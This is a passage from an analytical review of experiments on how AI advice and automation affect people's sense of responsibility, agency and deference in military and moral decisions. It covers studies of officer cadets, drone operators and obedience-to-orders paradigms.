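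Each cadet also rated responsibility only once per block, giving three answers in all. The cadets could see that the help on the screen had changed and were then asked a single question about responsibility, so any who wondered about the experiment's purpose could easily guess it. People who guess a hypothesis often give the answers that seem to be wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. A student officer helped recruit the cadets as part of his thesis, which may have made some of them keener to oblige. The 2023 account also does not mention varying the order of the blocks. If the recommendation always came last, boredom could have lowered the ratings too.

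Salatino and colleagues expected cadets who felt less responsible to attack more often. The proportion of attacks did not change reliably with the level of help, so the pilot gives no evidence that feeling less responsible made the cadets more likely to attack.

### Binding on the hard trials

The pilot also measured intentional binding. A tone followed the confirming keypress after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and cadets estimated the delay. The computer's help did not reliably change their estimates (p = 0.50), whereas binding had weakened as automation increased in Berberian and colleagues' flight simulator. Salatino and colleagues suggest that their three kinds of help were too similar to affect binding.

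The choice of delays may also have mattered. In the flight simulator, automation had no reliable effect at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, and two of the pilot study's three delays were shorter than that. The tone was also the same whether the cadet had attacked or held fire, so it signaled only that the computer had registered a decision, not whether anyone had died.

Binding did differ between types of trial, averaging 119 milliseconds on the hard trials, compared with 147 when an attack was safe and 146 when there was no enemy. Salatino and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because earlier work by Moretto and others found that a moral context strengthened binding. They suggested that cadets distanced themselves from decisions that might kill allies. They also pointed to evidence that young cadets have a weak sense of agency. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*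 likewise reports weaker implicit agency in officer cadets than in civilians when they disobey orders. But a generally weak sense of agency cannot explain why the same cadets showed less binding on some trials than on others.

A programming mistake is another possible cause. The program did not divide the three delays equally among the types of trial. If the hard trials got more of the 800-millisecond delays, cadets would have given longer estimates there for that reason alone. This would have made binding look weaker, because Salatino and colleagues subtracted every estimate from the same average delay of 500 milliseconds. If each of the 31 people got a different random order, such imbalances should mostly cancel out and would be an unlikely cause of a 28-millisecond difference. They would not cancel out if the program gave everyone the same order.

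### An aggressive adviser and a conservative one

In a second experiment, cadets again decided whether to attack when doing so might cause collateral damage. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) compared blocks of trials with no AI support, an "aggressive" AI and a "conservative" AI. The advice influenced cadets' decisions on the morally hard trials, and they felt less responsible with either AI than with none.

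The conservative AI also lowered responsibility ratings, which suggests that people feel less responsible when they get advice, whichever way it leans. If cadets only wanted someone to share the guilt of killing, an adviser that favoured restraint would help them less. Aggressive advice could still have a larger effect, though, and a cadet who holds fire may also want to share the guilt if allies die as a result.

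This time binding was stronger on the morally hard trials, as expected from Moretto's work. The programming mistake could explain the reversal, if it distorted the pilot in the way described above. The pilot's radar screen may also have contributed. Salatino and colleagues had themselves criticised it as too schematic, because cadets never learned how many people had died and did not see the victims as individuals. The grey squares might have reduced the hard trials to arithmetic, and a more vivid task could make the same choice feel more like the cadet's own.

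Mental effort is a less convincing explanation. Cadets in the pilot took 4.6 seconds on the hard trials and 2.3 to 2.8 seconds on the others, and people may judge time differently just after finishing a calculation. But hard trials presumably took more thought in both experiments, so effort alone should have moved binding in the same direction in both. Binding may not measure agency at all, so neither result is a good basis for saying that moral difficulty strengthens or weakens an operator's feeling of having acted. The drop in the ratings is better supported because it appeared in both experiments.

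### Fifteen seconds or four

In the team's third experiment, participants rated their responsibility after every decision instead of once per block. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers on scenarios with enemies, allies, civilians and important infrastructure. In the hard scenarios, attacking would remove enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could put allied troops at risk. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide. When the AI took part, they saw its recommendation after viewing the scenario but before making their final choice. They then saw an image of a good or bad outcome and rated their responsibility for the decision on the same scale from −100 to 100.

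The average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. This 6-point drop is statistically reliable (p = 0.002), but it is only about a quarter of the 25-point drop between the ring and the recommendation in the pilot. The drop may be smaller partly because participants here had seen the details and could form an opinion before seeing the AI's advice. It may also be smaller partly because, over 180 trials, they rated each decision just after making it instead of summing up a whole block from memory. They may also have fallen into the habit of giving nearly the same number each time, which would hide a real difference. Even so, 6 points is probably the safer estimate of the effect of advice, because a single rating after each block invites people to exaggerate the contrast between blocks.

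Time pressure had a smaller effect. Responsibility ratings averaged 73.3 when participants had 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 when they had 4. On the hard trials, they fell from 73.8 to 70.3. Salatino and colleagues took this as evidence that people under time pressure rely too heavily on automation, but the comparison can't show this because it combines trials with and without the AI. A simpler explanation is that people feel less responsible for a decision they had little time to think about.

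Four seconds may be a realistic time for a test of this kind, since some of the Israeli officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described checks on human targets that lasted seconds. But those officers were dealing with real people and could expect to live with the results, while the participants in Brussels went on to the next image. The participants also had only two possible answers, and *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, criticises earlier experiments for leaving no room for intermediate choices. An operator in a real control room might wait for the civilians to leave or ask for another camera angle, and having these options could make them feel more responsible for firing.

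### A delivery drone that always crashed

The Belgian experiments varied the machine's output but left people free to ignore it. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, instead had an AI remove options. They recruited civilians online to oversee an autonomous delivery drone and analysed answers from 274 of them. Each participant watched ten videos in which the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared on the screen, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, the AI kept all six actions available or greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

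In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always among the remaining options. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did, so that everyone had a failure to judge. Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with a single option felt much less responsible than people with two, four or six options, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. Two options were apparently enough for people to feel that they had made a choice. People with a single option could also reject it, but that freedom did not have the same effect. Participants rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions, and Faas and colleagues call the ability to do so a pseudo-choice because doing nothing could not have saved the drone.

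The apparent conflict with the Belgian results, where felt responsibility fell although both options stayed open, may arise because the two comparisons are different. The AI was part of the task in all four groups, so Faas and colleagues could not detect a drop caused by its mere presence. Their participants also saw only one version of the task, so they had nothing to compare it with and little chance of guessing the hypothesis. If the cadets' ratings fell partly because they could see the help come and go, an experiment with separate groups would not detect that part of the drop.

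Faas and colleagues also asked about control and knowledge, the two conditions philosophers usually set for blame. People with a single option were less inclined to say that they had caused the crash or could have prevented it, or that they could have foreseen it or understood why it happened. These answers were consistent with their feeling less responsible.

Yet the experimenters had arranged the crash so that nobody in any group could prevent it. Participants with six options did not know they were as powerless as those with one, so they felt responsible. Their sense of responsibility depended on how much control they seemed to have. An organisation could exploit this by giving operators a second option that makes no difference. The operators would feel more responsible and be more convincing scapegoats, but would have no more power over the result. Faas and colleagues warn designers against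 doing this.

### Evasion or accuracy?

Salatino and colleagues link the drop in participants' responsibility ratings to people's tendency to hold machines morally responsible. In their 2026 editorial, Lo Bue and colleagues, who include three of the same four researchers, cite all three experiments as evidence of "responsibility shift". "Shift" suggests that responsibility moved to someone or something else. But in the pilot and the time-pressure experiment, participants answered only about themselves, and a person can claim less responsibility without assigning more to the AI.

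Faas and colleagues asked about the AI and its developer. People with a single option gave the developer about as much responsibility as the other groups did. The result for the AI is less clear, because the paper's summary reports no change but its statistical test showed a difference between the groups with one option and six. The drop in people's ratings of their own responsibility was far more pronounced than any change in how they rated the AI. If they had been trying to pass the blame on, their ratings of the AI should have risen more clearly. Faas and colleagues also worry that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, but this may read too much into the answers. Someone can agree that "the system was responsible for the crash" and mean only that it caused the crash.

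An experiment with money provides better evidence that people use AI to evade responsibility. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum with another, who has no say. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports that people who involved an AI in the division gave away significantly less. Those who normally care about others were the most likely to involve it, as were those who assigned it more responsibility. They seem to have kept more money and shifted the responsibility to the AI. But these players chose to involve the AI, perhaps because they wanted an excuse. The cadets had no such choice, because the experimenters decided when the advice appeared. The money experiment is therefore a better comparison for a commander who asks for a machine's opinion to deflect blame than for an operator whose screen displays recommendations all day.

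Testing whether ratings are accurate requires an independent measure of how much the person contributed. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, calculated one from information theory:

Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will choose, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty left after learning what the machine recommended. For someone who accepts half of all items and rejects the other half, H(X) is 1 bit. Their responsibility is 0% if they always follow the machine's recommendation, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if they ignore it. If they follow it nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and their responsibility is 47%.

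In an experiment by Douer and Meyer, sixty students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A computer's recommendation appeared as a red or green light. The rectangles were easy to tell apart for half of the students and hard for the rest. Every student worked with two systems, one that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69% of the time, and then rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

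| Student's task | System | Ideal share | Observed share | Student's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students' ratings put the four situations in the same order as their observed shares, so on average they had a good idea of how much they had contributed. The ideal share is what a perfectly rational person would have contributed. Students with the hard task and the good system contributed almost four times that much, and would have scored better if they had just obeyed the light.

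Douer and Meyer also asked the students whether another person using each system would remain responsible, and their answers followed much the same pattern as their ratings of themselves. This suggests that they weren't only trying to protect themselves, since that would have given them no reason to excuse a stranger.

This is good evidence that people can report their contribution accurately when little is at stake. It is weaker evidence about moral responsibility, since the students were rating how far they had relied on a light. Their ratings also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually used it. That leaves room for self-deception when the stakes are higher, because an operator who wants to feel less responsible for a death can start by deciding that the system's judgment is better than their own.

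A study of legal decisions also gives weak support to the accuracy reading. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, people read one of three descriptions of a case in which the AI had a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew from small to large, the average rating of human control fell from 5.1 to 3.3 out of 7, and that of human responsibility from 5.6 to 3.9. The descriptions told readers how much authority the human had, so the ratings of control partly repeat what they had read. Still, readers treated responsibility as dependent on control. The effect of time pressure in Brussels also fits the accuracy reading, because a participant with four seconds has less control over the decision and can't easily shift blame onto a clock.

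The pilot study fits the accuracy reading less well. Across all trials, cadets chose the option with the lowest expected losses 94% of the time with only the ring and 96% with the recommendation. The recommendation also did not make them reliably faster on the hard trials. They apparently still thought for themselves and reached mostly the same decisions, yet they claimed 25 points less responsibility. Sharing the decision with a machine that reached the same answer is a poor excuse, since when two officers study the same target separately and both approve the strike, neither becomes half as responsible for it. Douer and Meyer's formula would still lower the cadets' responsibility, because it does not distinguish a person who obeys the machine from one who agrees with it.

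So people's ratings of their own responsibility seem broadly accurate when a machine really takes control away from them, but too low when it only gives advice. Evasion could explain this excess drop, but so could the pilot study's design. The drop was much smaller in the time-pressure experiment, which suggests that the design explains a good part of the excess. It is also unclear how much of the drop occurs because the adviser is a machine, since none of the Belgian experiments included a human adviser and orders from a person can also weaken the sense of agency. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that people take more responsibility for a failure when working with an AI than with a human colleague.

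The time-pressure experiment could have helped show whether participants were using the AI as an excuse or accurately reporting how much control they had. They rated their responsibility straight after seeing whether each decision had a good or bad outcome. If they were using the AI as an excuse, its presence should have lowered their ratings mainly after bad outcomes, whereas if they were reporting their control, it should have lowered them about as much after good ones. Salatino and colleagues analysed the ratings by type of trial, time limit and AI support, but did not report them separately by outcome.

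## How far does the AI's advice change what the operator decides?

In the first Brussels experiment, cadets who got advice claimed less responsibility but made nearly the same decisions as before. A machine can also change someone's decision without that person noticing. The effect on the decision matters more for judging blame than how responsible the person feels, because blame is fair only if the person could have decided otherwise. Experimenters measure this effect by asking people for a decision, showing them a machine's advice and letting them decide again. Even a large effect does not prove that anyone was unable to refuse, but if most people give way to the same advice, it is harsh to expect one operator to have resisted it.

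### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people play drone operators. On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a tick for enemies and half with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had shown. They answered and rated their confidence, and a robot then agreed or disagreed. They then answered again and either fired a missile or withdrew. To make people take the task seriously, the experimenters showed them pictures of children and of the devastation from a drone strike.

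The robot could not process the photographs, and it disagreed with participants on half of the trials regardless of whether they were right. It had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decision was theirs. They never found out which of their answers were correct.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
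| Reversed identification after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed decision to kill or spare after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept identification after agreement | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy of first identification | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell partly because there were only two possible answers, so a robot that contradicts someone who is right 72% of the time is wrong 72% of the time. A participant who switched answers every time the robot disagreed would have scored about 28% on those trials. Accuracy hardly changed when the robot agreed, so the loss across all trials was smaller, at roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

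The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred to a projected robot as often as to a life-sized one in the room. In the second experiment, people reversed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. A recommendation on an ordinary screen might therefore have a similar effect.

Participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm more than bad advice to refrain. That would be reassuring, but this resistance may depend on a reluctance to kill that is weaker in operators ordered to find targets.

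### Did people trust the robot too much?

The participants who deferred to the robot were mostly unsure to begin with. In the first experiment, those who reversed their identification had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who kept theirs. In the second, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. When two independent observers disagree, it makes sense to go with the more accurate one, so deferring was reasonable given what participants believed, but they were mistaken to believe in the robot's ability without evidence.

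A choice between two answers can also make a modest influence look large. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, let 89 people answer on a sliding scale instead. They estimated how much of a display was blue or orange, saw a machine's estimate and then revised their own. The weight they gave the advice is the share of the distance they moved towards it:

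Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who moves from 40% to 46% after the machine recommends 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.3, the typical average in earlier studies. Most of the 89 people seemed to average their own estimate with the machine's.

A reversal rate of 60% does not mean that people gave the advice more weight than their own judgment, because even a small weight can reverse a close decision. Suppose a drone operator thinks there is a 55% chance that a building holds enemies, and will fire if the chance is above 50%. A robot reports a 100% chance that the building holds civilians instead, and the operator gives that report a weight of 0.3. The operator's estimate falls to 38.5%, so the operator does not fire. An operator who started at 80% would end at 56% and still fire. Reversals still matter, because real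 decisions to fire are also yes or no.

Applying Douer and Meyer's formula to these results supports the same conclusion. Across agreements and disagreements, the final identification matched the robot's on about 79% of trials in the first experiment and 83% in the second. If people's final choices were split about equally between enemies and civilians, their share of responsibility was roughly 75% in the first experiment and 67% in the second. So they still contributed most of the decision, though the formula doesn't measure whether their judgment was good.

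Another objection is that armies would not buy a system that advises at random. If a system were usually right, the same willingness to defer to it would improve accuracy, so the losses in the table do not carry over to real weapons. Operators might also become more willing to defer to a reliable system, and less prepared for its rare mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy.

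### Labels on a gunner's screen

Unlike Holbrook's participants, who could not look at the symbol again, a gunner watching live video can keep looking. An Australian experiment tested that situation with 81 cadets, who played gunners protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon. In each 20-second clip, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. The cadets could click a mouse to shoot, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels imitating Athena AI's, and some of these labels were wrong.

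*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) reports that the labels made no statistically significant difference. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues), the 54 cadets who saw clear footage decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers suspected the footage was too clear for the labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred it for the other 27 cadets. These cadets did best with wrong labels (72.2%) and worst with none (66.7%), which looks like chance.

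Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted their own eyes, but their eyes often misled them. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how cadets responded to a wrong label when clear footage showed someone in military clothing. Cadets had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the person held a rifle, but only 32% if the person held a camera. They usually shot the person with the camera, which had an unusual shape. A correct label should have helped most there, but the model showed no reliable benefit from correct labels.

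The cadets were very confident even when they were wrong. This may explain the contrast with Holbrook's participants, who knew they were guessing. Advice seems to influence people who feel unsure, and they are not always the ones who are mistaken.

The cadets also had more reason to distrust the machine. The briefing warned them that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake. Holbrook's participants also heard from the robot itself that it was fallible, but they had no way to catch it making an error. Seeing a mistake may reduce deference more than a warning does.

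Labels may still matter despite the Australian result. In blurred footage, the estimated probability of a correct decision about a person with a rifle was 87% with wrong labels and 70% with none. That difference is large, but 27 cadets were too few to confirm it. The team's earlier pilot study had suggested that labels influence decisions.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Both trusting and ignoring machines have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Faulty tracking and identification by Patriot missile systems contributed to the accidents, as did a practice of relying on the systems' automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

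Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to find out who is prone to automation bias. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from a human analyst or an AI, and changed their answer 23% of the time. Random advice would contradict them about half the time, so they probably changed their answer in a little under half of the disagreements, less often than Holbrook's participants did.

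People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that people learn its limits as they gain more. But the differences are small, and the estimate for people with the most background rests on few participants, since only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The rates also include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so a low rate does not always mean better judgment.

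People changed their decisions on a human analyst's advice as well as an AI's. They switched most often for the human analyst when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when the description was "still in training". Some of what researchers call automation bias may just be a readiness to accept a second opinion.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often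 for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, so they had more reason to keep their answers. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

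The training does not seem to have made cadets better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about the number of all their easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI only confirmed a cadet's correct answer and keeping that answer was not a rejection of advice.

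The experiment also could not detect omission errors, in which an operator misses something because the machine raised no alert. It tested individuals, whereas officers work under procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if those procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions made higher up.

### Do people know that the advice changed their minds?

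In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 US cadets received moral advice from an adviser they had worked with for three months in a simulated command post. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets faced a dilemma with five options. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians would kill about 6 million people, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill about 4 million. The other options were compromises between these two.

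After the cadets had chosen, their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with the robot changed their answer, as did ten of the 21 with the human. The rates are almost identical, but with groups this small, the true difference could be about 25 percentage points either way. When the adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because the experimenters asked again. But every change after the second recommendation was towards saving civilians, which would be unlikely if cadets were only changing their answers at random.

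Few cadets attributed their answer to the adviser. In at most 8% of the explanations, they said in effect that they were following its orders. They wrote about the number of deaths, the innocence of civilians and the risks that soldiers accept. Several denied that the robot had any moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

The sceptics were not necessarily fooling themselves. Some may have been among the half who did not change their answer after the first recommendation. The others had received a reason along with the advice, and saving the most lives is a reason a person can sincerely adopt. If a cadet did so after thinking about it, the decision was as much their own as if a colleague had raised the point. But most of the cadets who changed their answer abandoned the new one as soon as the adviser stressed something else, which suggests that the advice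 mainly affected which reason they were thinking about.

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested more directly whether people notice such influence. Participants read advice from ChatGPT, randomly assigned to argue for or against sacrificing one person to save five from a runaway trolley, and then judged whether to do so. The advice swayed their judgments, yet 80% said they would have judged the same without it. But the judgments participants said they would have made alone differed depending on which advice they had read, almost as much as their actual judgments did, which suggests that many underestimated its influence. The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 people who correctly recalled the advice and its source, and the study used ChatGPT from December 2022. Still, random assignment makes this stronger evidence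 of unnoticed influence than the cadets' explanations.

Distrust of AI is a poor guide to how much AI influences someone. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred the AI's advice in 53.7% of dilemmas when they did not know its source and in 47% when they did. Yet Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT influenced decisions about as much as an expert did, and that susceptibility to the advice was unrelated to trust in AI. The advice did not affect every decision, and it had especially little effect on those based on negative emotions.

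People can also report an influence that is hard to find in their decisions. When the Australian cadets saw wrong labels on blurred footage, they said in 45.2% of cases that the labels had harmed their decision, although their accuracy was highest with those labels. Operators may therefore be mistaken about the machine's influence, whether they say that it misled them or that they would have fired anyway.

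Comparing decisions before and after advice avoids this problem, but only if the operator has made a decision before seeing the advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making operators deliberate before they see a recommendation, which would also give investigators a first judgment to compare with the final one. When software nominates the target, the operator starts from the machine's suggestion and has no earlier judgment to compare.

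## Does responsibility move to the person who gives the order?

Someone of higher rank usually approves an operator's strike, so when the operator feels less responsible, the officer who gave the order might feel more responsible. Armed forces rely on something like this when they hold commanders responsible for what their units do. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues have tested the idea in experiments where one person orders another to give a third person a real electric shock.

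### Ordering someone else to press the key

In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested 36 women in groups of three. One played the commander, one the agent and one the victim, and they rotated through all three roles. The agent pressed one of two keys. One key gave the victim a painful shock and earned the agent five cents, and the other did neither. In some blocks the agent chose for herself while the commander watched. In others the commander told her what to do on each trial, and both earned the money. A tone followed every keypress after an average of 500 milliseconds, and the commander and agent each estimated the delay.

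Agents who chose freely estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds on average, and agents under orders estimated it at 487, so binding shrank from 63 milliseconds to 13. Commanders estimated 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference between the two. If binding measures the sense of agency, orders reduced it in the agents without increasing it in the commanders.

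But these commanders made no movement themselves and were timing another woman's keypress. In a second experiment, with 33 women, commanders pressed a key to display an order on the agent's screen, then estimated the time from their own keypress to the tone. The agent had to obey in one condition and could ignore the order in another. In a third, she had to obey, but the computer scrambled the orders so that they matched the commander's choice only half the time. Commanders' estimates did not differ reliably among the three conditions. Caspar and colleagues concluded that when one person acts on another's orders, neither has a full sense of agency.

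The participants' ratings of their own responsibility, from 0 to 100%, fit that conclusion badly:

| Condition | Commander's rating | Agent's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agent free to disobey | 42% | 83% |
| Agent must obey | 90% | 37% |
| Agent must obey, orders scrambled | 64% | 36% |

When agents had to obey, they rated their responsibility an average of 46 points lower than when they could choose, and commanders rated theirs 48 points higher. By this measure, responsibility moved to the person giving the order. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders reported what they knew they ought to feel. That may be part of the explanation, but commanders also rated their responsibility 26 points lower when the computer scrambled their orders, which suggests that they were judging how far they had determined the outcome. Binding did not change even when the orders were scrambled. It may have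 been a poor measure here because the interval included the agent's reaction time and was therefore longer and more variable than usual.

Giving orders did not consistently make people harsher. In the first experiment, women chose slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than as free agents (29.2). In the second, they chose fewer as commanders (31.3) than as free agents (36.3). Caspar and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that victims in the second experiment could not tell whether a shock was the agent's own choice or the commander's, so agents could let the commander take the blame for shocks they chose themselves. If they are right, an officer in a control room faces the same temptation when outsiders cannot tell whether the officer or a program picked the target.

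### Rank and military training

The volunteers in 2018 were civilians, but soldiers take and give orders as part of their job. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared people of different ranks. All of them played the agent, and either chose freely or followed the experimenter's orders.

The first comparison was between 39 civilian students and 38 first-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The civilians showed stronger binding when they chose freely than when they obeyed. The cadets showed no reliable difference, because their binding was already weak when they chose freely. It did not matter whether a captain in uniform or a scientist in ordinary clothes gave the orders.

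The second comparison involved 28 junior cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets, who had trained as officers for about five years and reached the rank of lieutenant. The juniors and privates again showed no reliable difference between choosing and obeying, while the seniors resembled the civilians. Caspar and colleagues also recorded the N1, an early electrical brain response to the tone, as a sign of how fully people process the results of their actions. In both conditions, it was strong in the seniors and weak in the privates. Caspar and colleagues suggest that a life of following orders can make free choices feel like obedience, and that training officers to be accountable may reverse this.

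The researchers call the suggestion tentative because they compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone through training. In the first comparison, they also tested the first-year cadets at the very beginning of their course, when the cadets had hardly had time to get used to orders, and these cadets were about three years younger than the civilians. The seniors' binding under free choice was reliably stronger than the privates' but not reliably stronger than the junior cadets', and the seniors had far more schooling than the privates. One rival explanation, that only cadets with a strong sense of agency stay long enough to become seniors, looks unlikely because juniors who remained in the army had shown a weaker sense of agency than those who left.

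In *Neural correlates of the sense of agency in free and coerced moral decision-making*, Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of civilians and officer cadets as they played both agent and commander. In both roles, people showed less binding when they followed orders than when they chose freely. The researchers found no difference in brain activity between cadets and civilians after correcting for multiple comparisons. The study had only 19 cadets and 24 civilians (AlphaGalileo, *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?*), so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

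Even the basic effect of orders on binding does not always appear. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) found no effect on average among people inside a scanner, although people doing the same task outside it did show one. The case for using officer training to restore agency is therefore weak.

### A robot that carries out the order

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) replaced the human agent with a robot. Participants came in pairs and took turns as the victim. The other person sat in a separate room and pressed a button to order "shock" or "no shock". Live video showed the agent pressing the matching key and the victim's hand, which twitched when the shock came.

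Participants took three positions in turn. In one, they made the decision on each trial and a human agent, a member of the experimenters' team, pressed the key. In another, they made the decision and a non-humanoid robot pressed the key. In the third, they were intermediaries who passed the experimenter's orders on to the human agent. They earned five cents per shock in every position, and the human agent and the robot always obeyed.

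Caspar and colleagues ran the experiment with 40 people in a brain scanner and then with 48 people wearing scalp electrodes. The electrodes picked up the P3, a peak in brain activity about 400 milliseconds after the shock. The table gives how much the P3's height differed between trials with and without a shock.

| Participant's position | Felt responsibility, scanner | Felt responsibility, electrodes | P3 response to the shock |
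|---|---|---|---|
| Commanding a robot | 82% | 86% | 8.5 µV |
| Commanding a human | 81% | 76% | 5.1 µV |
| Passing on an order to a human | 56% | 56% | 5.4 µV |

Commanders in the electrode experiment felt about 10 points more responsible when a robot carried out the order than when a person did. In the scanner experiment, they felt about equally responsible. So using a robot did not lower commanders' sense of responsibility, and may have raised it. Caspar and colleagues reason that a commander can share responsibility with a person, who has their own intentions, but hardly with a device that has none. In both experiments, participants felt less responsible when they passed on someone else's order, and this difference was much larger than the one between robot and human subordinates.

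The larger P3 suggests that commanders also responded more to the victim's pain when a robot delivered it. Caspar and colleagues traced the difference to brain areas that include the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which are active when people see others in pain. The larger P3 could also mean that the robot held people's attention better. A slightly later brain response, which also distinguished shocks from no shocks, did not differ reliably between commanding a robot and commanding a human. The brain scans also showed no significant difference among the three positions, but with 23 usable participants, they could reliably detect only large differences.

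A twitching hand also draws more attention than a still one, so the researchers ran a third experiment with 31 people in which every order produced a visible twitch, whether painful or painless. A robot carried out all the orders. The P3 response to pain was stronger when participants made the decision (4.2 microvolts) than when they passed on an order (2.0 microvolts), so it did not depend on movement alone.

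Binding was about the same in all three positions in the electrode experiment. Nobody in that experiment pressed the shock key directly, so the result cannot show whether commanders and intermediaries had an equally strong sense of agency or an equally weak one. The researchers also discarded the time estimates of 20 of the 48 participants, most because they had ordered shocks almost never or almost every time, and the rest because they could not judge the delays.

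Commanders felt more responsible when they gave orders through the robot, but they ordered about as many shocks through it (an average of 22.6 out of 60) as through the human (22.5). Individuals who felt more responsible tended to order fewer shocks (a correlation of −0.39), but ordering fewer shocks could also have led them to report more responsibility, since someone who has ordered 50 shocks for money has a reason to claim less.

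Across the scanner and electrode experiments, 20 of the 88 participants refused to pass on some of the orders to shock, something the robot could not do. An army that replaces human intermediaries with machines loses such refusals, even if its commanders feel no less responsible.

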